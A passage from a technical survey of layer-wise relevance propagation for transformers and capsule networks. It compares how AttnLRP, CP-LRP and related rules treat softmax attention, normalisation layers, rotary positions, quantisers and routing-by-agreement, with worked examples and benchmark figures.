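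In the deletion test that Achtibat and colleagues ran on the language model LLaMA 2-7B, rollout did worse than a random order. It scored −0.64 on film reviews and −3.49 on Wikipedia text, while random orders scored about zero. A negative score means that deleting the tokens ranked least relevant did more damage than deleting those ranked most relevant. The more recent *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes narrower claims for the method. It uses "influence" only for the propagation that rollout encodes, and distinguishes this from how the transformer's internal vectors change.

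### Expanding the softmax around zero

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to know how much each translated word depends on the source sentence and how much on the words already translated. Conservation suits this question because it turns scores into proportions of a fixed total. To carry relevance through the softmax, they treated each attention weight as a function f of its n logits and expanded it around the point where all logits are zero. Logit xᵢ then has the term

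zᵢ = f(0)/n + xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

with the derivative at the actual logits. The constant f(0) belongs to no logit in particular, so the rule divides it equally. It then distributes relevance in proportion to the positive terms and ignores the negative ones.

The earlier logits of 2 and 0 gave weights of 0.88 and 0.12. For the first weight, the constant f(0) is 0.5, and dividing it equally gives each logit 0.25. The first logit's term is then 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46, while the second's is just its 0.25 share of the constant. The second logit therefore receives about 35% of the first weight's relevance, although raising the second logit would lower the first weight.

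Voita and colleagues left out negative contributions because heatmaps that included them did not show reasonable patterns, so their method can't show that a word counted against a prediction. Their main findings concern totals over the whole source sentence. For example, the source's share fell as the translation progressed, and it dropped sharply when the translation started with even one random word. The equal division probably distorts such comparisons less than it distorts scores for single words, because both sides of a comparison are affected in the same way.

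### Normalising the two factors

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) concentrates on two other failures. The total relevance doubles when both factors of a product receive its full relevance, and scores become very large when large terms nearly cancel, which also happens in residual additions. For example, if a layer adds 1,000 and −999, and the sum has a relevance of 1, the terms receive relevances of 1,000 and −999.

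Their remedy rescales each side's relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its total. The two sides of a matrix product each get half, as they later would in AttnLRP. In the residual addition, the terms get about 0.5003 and 0.4997. These scores are stable, but the second term gets a positive score even though it lowered the sum by 999.

Chefer and colleagues build the final heatmap from the relevance of the attention weights, not from relevance that has reached the inputs. For each attention matrix, they multiply each weight's relevance by its gradient, keep the positive results and average them over the heads. They then combine the layers as rollout does. The gradients make the map specific to a class, unlike rollout's. Achtibat and colleagues point out that the product approximates a squared relevance, so the scores are no longer shares of the output, and that the method leaves out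 counteracting evidence. They excluded this LRP variant and the one by Voita and colleagues from their comparisons because both were numerically unstable in preliminary experiments.

### Holding the weights fixed

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, first worked out how far gradient times input departs from conservation in an attention head. Let x be the token vectors that the head reads, x′ the vectors that supply its queries, y its outputs and q its logits. They showed that

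Σ R(x) + Σ R(x′) = Σ R(y) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

where Covⱼ is the covariance between logits and token vectors, weighted by the attention that position j pays to each token. The covariance is rarely zero, because the head computes the logits from the same token vectors.

For example, let two tokens have values of 1 and 0 and logits of 2 and 0. The output is 0.88, and the covariance is 0.88 · 0.12 · 2 · 1 ≈ 0.21. Gradient times input counts the covariance twice, once through the token vectors and once through the query, so it assigns 0.88 + 0.42 = 1.30, almost 50% more than the output.

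CP-LRP removes this excess by treating the attention weights as constants. The head then becomes a linear layer, and the epsilon rule applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢpᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the weight that position j gives to token i. The query side receives no relevance. In code, this only requires blocking the gradient at the attention weights and then computing gradient times input. Ali and colleagues treat normalisation layers similarly.

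They tested the two changes separately. In one test they replaced every word of a sentence with a placeholder, restored the words from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the model's probability for the correct class. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, a random order scored 0.664, rollout 0.713 and gradient times input 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant raised the score to 0.855, holding only normalisation constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, holding only the attention weights constant lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911.

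The attention rule mattered more in a second test, which removed words from least to most relevant and measured the error in the model's output. With normalisation already fixed, the rule reduced the error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56. So most of CP-LRP's early advantage came from normalisation, and these results are weak evidence on whether attention weights should receive relevance. The name CP-LRP also refers to more than one procedure. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and not in the feed-forward blocks.

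CP-LRP cannot explain why one token attends to another. Suppose a prompt lists several people with their birthplaces and then asks where Anna was born. An attention head matches "Anna" in the question with the entry for Anna and copies "Oslo" from it. CP-LRP assigns relevance to "Oslo" because its value reached the output. "Anna" in the question determined which value the head copied, but it receives relevance only if some of its own value also reached the output.

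### AttnLRP's rule for the softmax

AttnLRP starts from the general form of a first-order expansion at the actual input. Logit xᵢ receives, from every attention weight sⱼ, the slope times xᵢ, multiplied by the relevance R′ⱼ of that weight and divided by sⱼ. The slopes of a softmax are

∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ = sⱼ(δᵢⱼ − sᵢ),  where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise

The factor sⱼ cancels, which leaves

Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

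The bracket compares the relevance that weight i received with the amount it would have received if relevance were split in proportion to the attention weights. It is positive if token i contributed more per unit of attention than the average token, which means that attending to it more would have helped. If every token contributed equally per unit, shifting attention would have made no difference, so every logit receives zero relevance.

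The softmax rule doesn't pass all the relevance back to the logits. When all N logits are zero, each softmax output is still 1/N, which can't be attributed to any logit. Achtibat et al. assign this amount to the expansion's hidden bias term. They argue that earlier variants became unstable because those variants assigned this relevance to the logits instead. You et al. describe the softmax rule as conserving relevance locally, which is correct only if the hidden bias counts as a recipient.

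Suppose the logits are 2 and 0 and the incoming relevance is (1, 0). The first logit receives 2 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second receives 0, and the hidden bias absorbs the remaining 0.76. Adding 1 to both logits leaves the weights at 0.88 and 0.12 and the model's output unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the relevances become 3 · 0.12 = 0.36 and 1 · (0 − 0.12) = −0.12. With logits of 102 and 100, they would be about 12.2 and −11.9. The sum is always 0.24, but its division depends on where the logits lie relative to zero, and zero has no special role in softmax. The rule of Voita and colleagues has the same problem, since this shift changes its shares from 65% and 35% to about 80% and 20%.

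A bias on the keys produces such a shift because adding the same vector to every key adds the same number to all the logits of a given query. The keys' half of the logits' relevance is (0.12, 0) without the shift and (0.18, −0.06) with it. If the bias keeps its own share, it absorbs 0.06 and −0.06, and the tokens receive 0.12 and 0 as before, so the word scores stay the same. If the software spreads that share over the tokens, or if the shift comes from a component that all the token vectors have in common, the word scores change. In either case, the relevance of individual logits and keys changes, which is a problem for researchers who study it.

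In the two-token example from the beginning, the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 could come from logits of 1.10 and 0, or from 0 and −1.10. The two AttnLRP rows are based on the assumption that the shift between these pairs comes from the token vectors.

| One head, weights 0.75 and 0.25, values 4 and 8, output 5 | First token | Second token | Token that supplies the query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
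| AttnLRP, logits 1.10 and 0 | 1.29 | 1 | −0.21 | 2.09 |
| AttnLRP, logits 0 and −1.10 | 1.5 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 2.09 |
| Fall in output when the value is set to zero | 3 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Fall in output when the token is masked | −3 | 1 | – | −2 |

CP-LRP exactly matches the effect of setting a token's value to zero while the attention weights stay fixed. Masking a token also removes it from the softmax, so the other token gets all the attention. Masking the first token therefore raises the output from 5 to 8, even though CP-LRP gives that token the higher score. AttnLRP accounts for the attention that the first token takes from a larger value, but only as a small deduction. In one row the deduction applies to the first token because it draws attention, and in the other it applies to the second because it does not. Both are correct relative to a logit of zero.

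### The 2024 results on LLaMA 2

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP in a deletion test on LLaMA 2-7B, where higher scores are better. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on IMDB reviews and 10.93 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, while CP-LRP scored 1.72 and 7.85. Integrated Gradients scored 1.23 and 4.05. A later version of the method by Chefer and colleagues, which weights attention by gradients alone and does not use LRP, scored 1.61 and 9.79, higher than CP-LRP on Wikipedia.

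The differences between AttnLRP and CP-LRP are far larger than the reported margins of error, but attention may not account for all of them, because LLaMA 2 also multiplies signals in its gated feed-forward layers. Achtibat and colleagues observe that AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP grows with the number of nonlinear components, including weighted feed-forward layers. On the question-answering model Flan-T5-XL, which they describe as using only standard attention layers, AttnLRP placed the most relevance on a token within the correct answer in 94% of cases, and CP-LRP did so in 91%.

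Results on images are another reason for caution. On a vision transformer, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with a less noisy rule for linear layers. AttnLRP scored 6.19 with that same rule. Changing the rule for linear layers therefore affected the score much more (3.53) than changing the treatment of attention (0.13).

### A test against leave-one-out effects

You et al. compared the two methods on BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer, using versions trained to classify the sentiment of short SST sentences and longer IMDB reviews. BERT's feed-forward layers have no gates, so the attention rule should matter more here than in LLaMA. To measure each token's leave-one-out effect, they masked the token and recorded the change in the predicted class's score. They correlated these effects with the relevance scores within each text and averaged the correlations. They also computed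 a deletion gap, which is the result of deleting the least relevant tokens first minus the result of deleting the most relevant first. A larger gap is better.

| Scores on BERT | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
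| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out is more than twice AttnLRP's, even though masking a token changes the attention weights of all the others and CP-LRP ignores these changes. On IMDB the two methods are practically equal. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features.

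The deletion tests don't produce a clear winner. On SST, AttnLRP was better at finding the words whose removal did the most damage, while CP-LRP was better at finding those whose removal did little. On IMDB, CP-LRP had the larger gap, the reverse of the LLaMA result on reviews from the same collection. Leave-one-out had a smaller gap than either method on both datasets. The effect of removing one word may not predict the effect of removing many, and the IMDB test removed blocks of 16 tokens.

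You and colleagues also stopped AttnLRP from passing relevance through the attention weights in selected layers. On SST, doing this in layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from a single layer, while layers 1 to 3 made almost no difference. Doing it in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from doing it in every layer. The deletion gap was largest, at 0.98, when only the first layer kept AttnLRP's rule. They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

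The IMDB figures support this only in part. Switching off relevance through the attention weights in the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, the highest value in that series, but switching it off in only the last two lowered the correlation to 0.20. On these longer texts, this relevance seems to have helped in the last layers and done some harm in the earlier ones. But the differences are small, and the paper's tables include no margins of error.

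Softmax propagation might go wrong for two reasons, according to You and colleagues. First, equal logits produce an even spread of attention, which reflects the softmax's default behaviour more than any evidence in the input. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over tokens whose removal would change almost nothing. This criticism applies better to the rule of Voita and colleagues than to AttnLRP's. AttnLRP's formula gives no relevance to a logit of zero, or to equal logits when the incoming relevance is even.

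Their second reason is that a linear approximation at the actual logits misses the effect of large changes. They expect the problem to be worst when logits are large but similar, because attention then looks flat even though each token can have a strong influence. The formula does give wrong scores in this case. With logits of 10 and 10 and an incoming relevance of (1, 0), the rule assigns 5 and −5. Setting the first logit to zero would remove nearly all of the first token's attention, which would reduce relevance by only about 1, so the score of 5 overstates the effect by a factor of five.

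The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the softmax, because AttnLRP also halves the relevance that flows through the values. You and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with CP-LRP covers both changes. Halving the relevance at the values and discarding the other half would separate the two effects. You and colleagues also normalised the maps, which may have affected these correlations, as in the linear-attention experiment.

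The paper acknowledges further limits. Its transformer results come from BERT alone, masking may create inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and it tests only one set of LRP design choices and offers no improved rule.

### Explaining why one token attends to another

The case for CP-LRP is strongest when a model's predictions depend mainly on the information the tokens carry. You et al. cite earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well after researchers replaced learned attention with fixed patterns that ignored the input. Treating the weights as constants loses nothing in such a model, but in the example about Anna's birthplace it loses the match between the question and the entry, which selects the answer.

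AttnLRP can assign relevance to that match, and researchers still use it for this broader coverage. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) applied it to language models that also process images or sound. They compared the total relevance of the image or audio tokens with that of the text tokens. Text received most of the relevance, and the imbalance tended to be greatest on examples that the models got wrong. They then adjusted the keys and values during generation to raise the relevance of the image tokens. On a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, this raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The gain suggests that relevance totals over large groups of tokens track something the model uses. It is weaker evidence for the scores of single tokens, because errors in how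 the softmax rule divides relevance among tokens can cancel within a group.

Explaining why a head attended more to one token than another doesn't require going through the softmax, because it is enough to explain the difference between their logits. This difference stays the same when a constant is added to both logits, and it contains only products of queries and keys, which the equal split can divide. For Anna's entry and a competing one, the resulting scores would show which parts of the question and of the two entries made the head attend more to Anna's, but not how much the final answer depended on that difference in attention.

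## What is lost at normalisation layers, position encodings and discrete lookups?

The softmax in an attention layer lets a hidden bias absorb part of the relevance. In a normalisation layer, the same thing can happen to almost all of it. For a token's vector x with N entries, the two common versions are

LayerNorm: yⱼ = γⱼ · (xⱼ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + βⱼ
RMSNorm: yⱼ = γⱼ · xⱼ / √((1/N) Σₖ xₖ² + ε)

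The network learns the factors γⱼ and the shifts βⱼ. The constant ε, often about 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the ε of the epsilon rule. Multiplying by γⱼ and subtracting the mean are linear steps, so the epsilon rule covers them. The division is the difficult step because every entry of the vector affects the denominator.

### Relevance collapse

Ali and colleagues proved that gradient times input never conserves relevance through this division. For LayerNorm without γ and β, they obtained

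Σ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var(x)/(Var(x) + ε)) · Σ R(yᵢ)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about one millionth of the relevance reaches the inputs. In a Taylor expansion at the actual input, the bias term absorbs the rest.

Normalisation removes scale, so doubling every entry of the input x hardly changes the output. Gradient times input, summed over all entries, measures how fast the output changes as the whole vector is scaled up, so the sum is close to zero.

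Individual scores can still be large. For x = (3, 4), RMSNorm with γ = 1 divides by √12.5 ≈ 3.54 and outputs 0.85 and 1.13. For the first output, gradient times input gives the first input a score of 0.54 and the second a score of −0.54. The negative score makes sense because removing the second input would raise the first output to 1.41. But the two scores sum to zero, so they do not account for the output of 0.85.

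The effect of a normalisation layer depends on where it sits. The original transformer normalises after each residual addition, so all the relevance has to pass through the division. Many later models normalise only the copy of the vector that enters an attention or feed-forward layer, and the residual connection carries relevance around the normalisation. But these models usually normalise once more just before the output, and all the relevance has to pass through that step.

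Ali and colleagues compared the sum of all input scores with the model's output for many examples. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sums of the gradient-times-input scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. A user who read those scores as shares of the output would have misjudged even whether the output was high or low.

### Treating the denominator as a constant

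The remedy is to treat the denominator as a fixed number while computing the explanation. Each output then passes its relevance unchanged to the entry it came from. RMSNorm has no further step, so the first input receives all 0.85 and the second receives nothing. In LayerNorm, the epsilon rule then distributes some relevance to the other entries because they contribute to the mean.

| Scores for the first RMSNorm output at (3, 4), value 0.85 | First input | Second input | Sum |
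|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Denominator held constant | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 1.13 | −0.28 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 5.12 | −4.27 | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out, removed input set to zero | 0.85 | −0.57 | 0.28 |

Holding the denominator constant means that the second input receives no relevance for reducing the first output from 1.41 to 0.85. This omission can matter in a real model because a word usually contributes to many entries of a vector at once. Removing a single entry from a vector of 4,096 equal entries raises the others by only about 0.01%. But suppose one word contributes a vector of length 3 and another contributes a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. Their sum has length 5. Without the second word the length is 3, so RMSNorm makes the first word's part two thirds larger, however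 many entries the vector has. With the denominator held constant, the second word gets no negative score for shrinking the first word's part.

Integrated Gradients restores the total, but its scores for this layer are hard to defend. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the first output rises to nearly 0.85 within the first few thousandths of the path and then stays there, while the gradients for the two inputs continue to have opposite signs. The scores depend on ε, and raising it to 10⁻⁵ changes them to 4.49 and −3.65, although the output is practically the same. A numerical approximation can also miss the initial rise. With 20 evenly spaced steps, the number Achtibat and colleagues used in their comparisons, the scores would be 1.95 and −1.95, which again sum to zero. In a full model the problem is probably milder at later layers, where a baseline of zeros at the input doesn't produce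 a vector of zeros.

The experimental support for holding the denominator constant is fairly strong. Ali and colleagues tested it on nine datasets of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and digits. Without any change to the attention rule, it improved on gradient times input in both tests on all nine. On tweets labelled by emotion, the score for restoring the most relevant words first rose from 0.652 to 0.735, while the attention rule alone raised it to 0.675. So avoiding the collapse improved the attributions more than ignoring suppression effects harmed them. The experiments did not include a rule that conserves the total and accounts for suppression, as the Shapley values do here.

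### How much the reference point decides

Ali and colleagues introduced the constant denominator as a practical fix. Achtibat and colleagues call it a heuristic and derived the same rule from deep Taylor decomposition by expanding the division around a vector of zeros. At zero, only xⱼ affects output j to first order, so it receives all the relevance.

The approximation is very poor. At zero, the slope is 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. For an input of 3, the linear term is 3,000, but the output is 0.85. The derivation works only because it doesn't treat this error as a contribution that takes relevance away from the input. The slope determines which inputs receive relevance, but its size no longer matters.

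AttnLRP expands the softmax around the actual input instead. Achtibat and colleagues justify the difference by noting that, for an input of zero, normalisation returns zero and so leaves no constant over, whereas softmax returns 1/N. This is a reason to treat the two functions differently, but it doesn't show that either expansion point divides relevance correctly. With logits of 2 and 0, expanding the softmax around zero too would give the first logit 0.57 of the relevance of its softmax weight, instead of 0.24. Expanding normalisation around the actual input would bring back the collapse.

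In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined this freedom in ReLU networks. Such a network is linear within small regions of its input space, so a first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. They proved that expanding one layer at a time doesn't enlarge the permitted region, because the layers above still restrict it.

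They then checked where the reference points of common rules lie, using a small three-layer network with random weights and 1,000 random inputs. For the gamma rule, which gives more weight to positive contributions but keeps the negative ones, only 38.7% of the reference points had the same gradient as the input. The share in the same region as the input could be lower still, since two regions can have equal gradients. The network was untrained, so the figure is weak evidence about models in use, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules don't enforce the condition their derivation depends on.

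Their two main proofs cover the case where the condition holds. If the reference points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the layer-by-layer method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the reference point. With a reference point of zero, that is gradient times input, the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. If the reference points move with the input, their movement changes the scores further down, and a suitable choice of movement can produce any explanation.

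How a lower layer distributes relevance can depend on whether the reference point moves with the input. For the neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (3, 4), a reference point fixed at (2.2, 4.4) gives x₁ a relevance of 2(x₁ − 2.2) = 1.6. The w²-rule uses the same reference point here but moves it whenever the input changes, so the relevance of x₁ is 0.8(2x₁ − x₂), which is also 1.6. Only the second expression depends on x₂, so a layer below, which expands these expressions in turn, would distribute the same 1.6 differently.

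Sixt and colleagues showed in 2020 that some rules, including the z⁺-rule, give nearly the same heatmap after the parameters of a network's last layer are replaced with random numbers. These rules multiply relevance by matrices without negative entries, and the product of many such matrices soon distributes any incoming relevance across the inputs in the same proportions. Total relevance is conserved, but the heatmap hardly depends on which class it is supposed to explain. Using the epsilon rule in the upper layers reduces this problem in image networks.

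Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to choose the reference points. Their proofs don't apply directly to transformers, whose softmax and normalisation layers aren't piecewise linear. But they undermine the use of a deep Taylor derivation as evidence for a rule, because a different reference point would have supported a different rule. The case for the constant denominator rests on the nine datasets.

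### Relevance that goes to biases and positions

Even with these rules, the visible inputs don't receive all the relevance, because the shifts βⱼ and the biases of linear layers absorb some of it. When Ali and colleagues compared summed scores with outputs, they still found small discrepancies under their own rules and suspected that the biases caused them.

Software can spread a bias's share of the relevance over the inputs, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that this can make the scores unstable. An entry close to zero, which would usually get little relevance, also receives part of that share. If the entry is small only because large terms cancelled, the epsilon rule turns the relevance it received into large scores of opposite sign.

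Relevance can also go to position encodings. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer has to supply each token's position separately. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that existing LRP methods for transformers neglect this information. Their method, PA-LRP, keeps AttnLRP's rules for the words and adds rules that assign relevance to positions.

Some models add a position vector P to the word's vector E before the first block. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of the sum between them. Bakish and colleagues prove that leaving out the position's share violates conservation. This loss occurs only if a method reports E's share alone. Ali and colleagues measured relevance at the sum, which loses nothing but gives word and position one combined score.

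Llama and many other current models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The match between a query and a key therefore depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Position multiplies the signal in this scheme, and PA-LRP applies AttnLRP's equal split in every layer, assigning half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. CP-LRP could not use this rule because it assigns no relevance to queries or keys.

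The equal split is questionable here because it implies a baseline of zero. Replacing a rotation with zeros would erase the query or key, whereas the natural way to remove position is to leave the vector unrotated. A token at position zero isn't rotated, yet its position receives half the relevance. The formula doesn't depend on the angle, so the relevance it assigns to position may largely reflect how relevant the query and key were. Moving every token ten places along also doesn't change how well any query matches any key, so it is arbitrary to credit the distance between two tokens to either one's position.

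Bakish and colleagues compared the method with AttnLRP on models that classify film reviews. They measured the model's score for the class as it received more of the relevant tokens (higher is better) and the squared error in its output (lower is better).

| Film reviews, generation version of the test | LLaMA 2-7B: class score | LLaMA 2-7B: error | Tiny-LLaMA: class score | Tiny-LLaMA: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
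| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.803 | 8.065 |
| Position relevance only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.788 | 3.918 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.806 | 4.915 |

PA-LRP reduced the error by 14.5% on LLaMA 2-7B and by 39% on Tiny-LLaMA. The paper's text gives PA-LRP's reduction on Tiny-LLaMA as 51.41%, but that figure matches the variant that uses only position relevance. In the pruning version of the test, PA-LRP's error on Tiny-LLaMA was slightly higher than AttnLRP's (4.082 against 4.030). On LLaMA 3-8B with no training for the task, PA-LRP reduced the error from 66.4 to 61.3 on multiple-choice questions and from 41.7 to 40.5 on next-word prediction.

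Position relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as a sign that positions carry much of the signal. Given how the rotary rule works, the result could also mean that queries and keys carry much of it. Scrambling the positions while leaving the words unchanged would help distinguish these explanations.

PA-LRP also adds up the scores differently from AttnLRP, keeping only positive contributions and summing them separately for each layer. When Bakish and colleagues removed this layer-by-layer summation, the class score on LLaMA 2-7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, so the improvement depends heavily on the summation. Because PA-LRP discards negative contributions, its final scores no longer add up to the output, although restoring conservation was one of the reasons for the method.

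On image transformers, PA-LRP was better at identifying patches whose removal did little damage, by an average of 3.97 points across three model sizes. But in half the comparisons, it was worse than AttnLRP at finding the patches whose removal did the most damage.

### Quantised tokenisers

Some models convert a continuous signal into tokens by vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, or codebook. With entries of 1 and 3, for example, an input of 2.1 becomes 3. Small changes to the input leave the result at 3, so the gradient is zero and gradient times input assigns the input no relevance, even though setting the input to zero would change the result to 1. In a Taylor expansion at the actual input, the bias accounts for the entire output, much as it does in normalisation.

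We could again pass the relevance through the lookup unchanged. That would conserve the total, but the scores wouldn't show that an input of 1.9 would have selected the other entry. A router's choice of experts is similarly discontinuous.

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) had difficulty with models of this kind in *Beyond Accuracy*. They studied six large pretrained models for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to see whether relevance fell on the brain regions expected for each task. They mainly used AttnLRP, but it was numerically unstable for BrainOmni and NeuroRVQ, so they used gradient times input for those two models.

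BrainOmni's maps spread relevance across the whole scalp. Širca and colleagues suggest that its quantiser may disrupt propagation, or that its transformer works on abstract tokens that don't correspond to single electrodes. The use of gradient times input can't fully explain the spread, because the same method gave sharply focused maps for NeuroRVQ. The other models were analysed with a different method, which makes them harder to compare with these two, especially as gradient times input collapses at LayerNorm.

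Zero was also a poor substitute for a missing signal in BrainOmni. When Širca and colleagues set each channel to zero with probability one half, average accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points. It fell by only 2.4 points when they removed the channels instead. Scores that measure contributions relative to zero may therefore partly reflect how the model handles a flat channel.

The cause of BrainOmni's diffuse maps could be tested by switching off quantisation at inference, which Širca and colleagues found the model doesn't need for its robustness to noise. If the maps remained diffuse, the abstract tokens would be the more likely cause.

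## What does relevance mean in a capsule network, which routes by agreement?

A capsule network sets the connections between two layers in a loop, where each pass depends on the result of the one before. By contrast, an attention layer computes its weights once, and a quantiser picks its codebook entry once. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced what became the most common version, built to recognise handwritten digits.

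A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a certain object or part is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and orientation. A lower capsule might respond to a curved stroke, and a higher capsule, its parent, to the digit 6. The routing loop determines how strongly each lower capsule feeds each possible parent. These strengths differ from image to image, so they can look like an explanation of the network's output.

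### Two passes of routing

Lower capsule i multiplies its vector by a learned matrix for each possible parent j. The result, û(j|i), is a prediction vector: an estimate of what the parent's vector should be if the part belongs to it. Every pass of the loop then performs four steps:

cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)
sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ û(j|i)
vⱼ = ‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²) · sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖
bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + û(j|i) · vⱼ

The first step applies a softmax over the parents to turn the logits bᵢⱼ, which start at zero, into coupling coefficients, so the couplings of each lower capsule sum to 1. The second step adds up the weighted predictions for each parent. The third step, the squashing function, keeps the direction of the sum but brings its length below 1. For example, a length of 1 becomes 0.5, and a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. The last step measures agreement by the dot product of prediction and output, which is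 large if the two point the same way. The next pass couples each lower capsule more strongly to the parents it agreed with.

Suppose two lower capsules both predict (1, 0) for parent A, but for parent B one predicts (0, 1) and the other (0, −1). In the first pass every coupling is 0.50, so A receives (1, 0) and has length 0.50. The predictions for B cancel, leaving B at 0. Agreement is 0.50 with A and 0 with B, so the couplings to A rise to 0.62 and those to B fall to 0.38. In the second pass A receives (1.24, 0), and its length rises to 0.61.

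Removing one lower capsule reduces A to 0.28 if the couplings stay at 0.62. If routing runs again without that capsule, A falls to 0.20. Nothing now cancels the remaining capsule's prediction for B, so both parents agree with the remaining capsule equally well and its couplings return to 0.50.

The two capsules contribute to A in the same way, so a method that treats them alike and conserves A's length must give each 0.30. This score matches neither the loss of 0.33 with fixed couplings nor the loss of 0.41 with new routing. A score for A alone also cannot reflect the change in B, whose length rises from 0 to 0.20 after the removal and new routing. A and B are then tied, so A has lost its entire lead of 0.61, with 0.41 due to A's decline and 0.20 to B's rise.

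### The claim that couplings already explain the output

Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018), in *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, argue that routing itself serves as an attribution method. With each routing pass, they expect the couplings of irrelevant capsules to move toward zero and those of the responsible capsules to grow. The strong connections then form a relevance path, which "eliminates the need for a backward process".

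Their example is a face detector that finds eyes, a nose and a mouth with high probability but no face, because the parts' predictions for the face disagree. This is a good explanation, and it also applies to parent B above. But it comes from the prediction vectors, not the couplings, which are still 0.38 each for B even though B receives nothing.

The paper also states that the couplings into each class capsule sum to 1 over the lower capsules, which would make them look like shares of the class's score. In the algorithm of Sabour and colleagues, each lower capsule's couplings sum to 1 over the parents. The two couplings into A add up to 1.24. If A were the only parent, every coupling would be 1 whatever the image contained.

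A coupling measures how well a lower capsule agrees with one parent relative to the others, which can differ greatly from the capsule's effect on the output. If we add a third lower capsule that predicts (−1, 0) for A and (0, 0) for B, its coupling to A is 0.45 in the second pass, close to the 0.55 of the other two, but adding it cuts A's length from 0.61 to 0.30. Softmax weights are never negative, so the coupling cannot show that this capsule reduces A's length. A capsule whose predictions are all zero would have a coupling of 0.50 and contribute nothing.

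A capsule's couplings also depend on the other capsules. In the two-capsule example, removing one capsule lowers the remaining capsule's coupling to A from 0.62 to 0.50, although its predictions haven't changed.

Even a correct path through the capsule layers would lead back only to the lower capsules, not to individual pixels. In the digit network of Sabour and colleagues, two convolutional layers come before routing, and each of the 1,152 lower capsules takes input from a 17×17-pixel patch of a 28×28 image. Finding which pixels in the patch mattered still requires a backward pass or a removal test.

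Shahroudnejad and colleagues varied the two numbers in a digit capsule's output and looked at how the reconstructed digit changed. They also examined the misclassified images among 1,000 test digits and found that the correct class nearly always had the second-longest vector. These experiments don't test the couplings, because both results concern the class capsules' outputs and could occur even if the couplings were uninformative.

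### Fixed couplings or the unrolled loop

If we hold the couplings at their final values, much as CP-LRP holds attention weights, a capsule layer becomes a weighted sum followed by a rescaling. The epsilon rule then gives lower capsule i the following share of parent j's relevance:

cᵢⱼ · (û(j|i) · sⱼ) / ‖sⱼ‖²

This score includes the size and direction of the prediction, which the coupling alone leaves out. In the three-capsule example, the opposing capsule scores −0.21 and the other two score 0.25 each.

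Such scores explain the output given the network's assignment of parts to wholes, but they don't explain the assignment itself. Sabour and colleagues tested their network on pairs of overlaid digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average. A stroke in such an image could belong to either digit, and which one the network assigns it to depends on the other strokes. To credit those strokes for the choice, an attribution method has to propagate relevance back through the routing loop.

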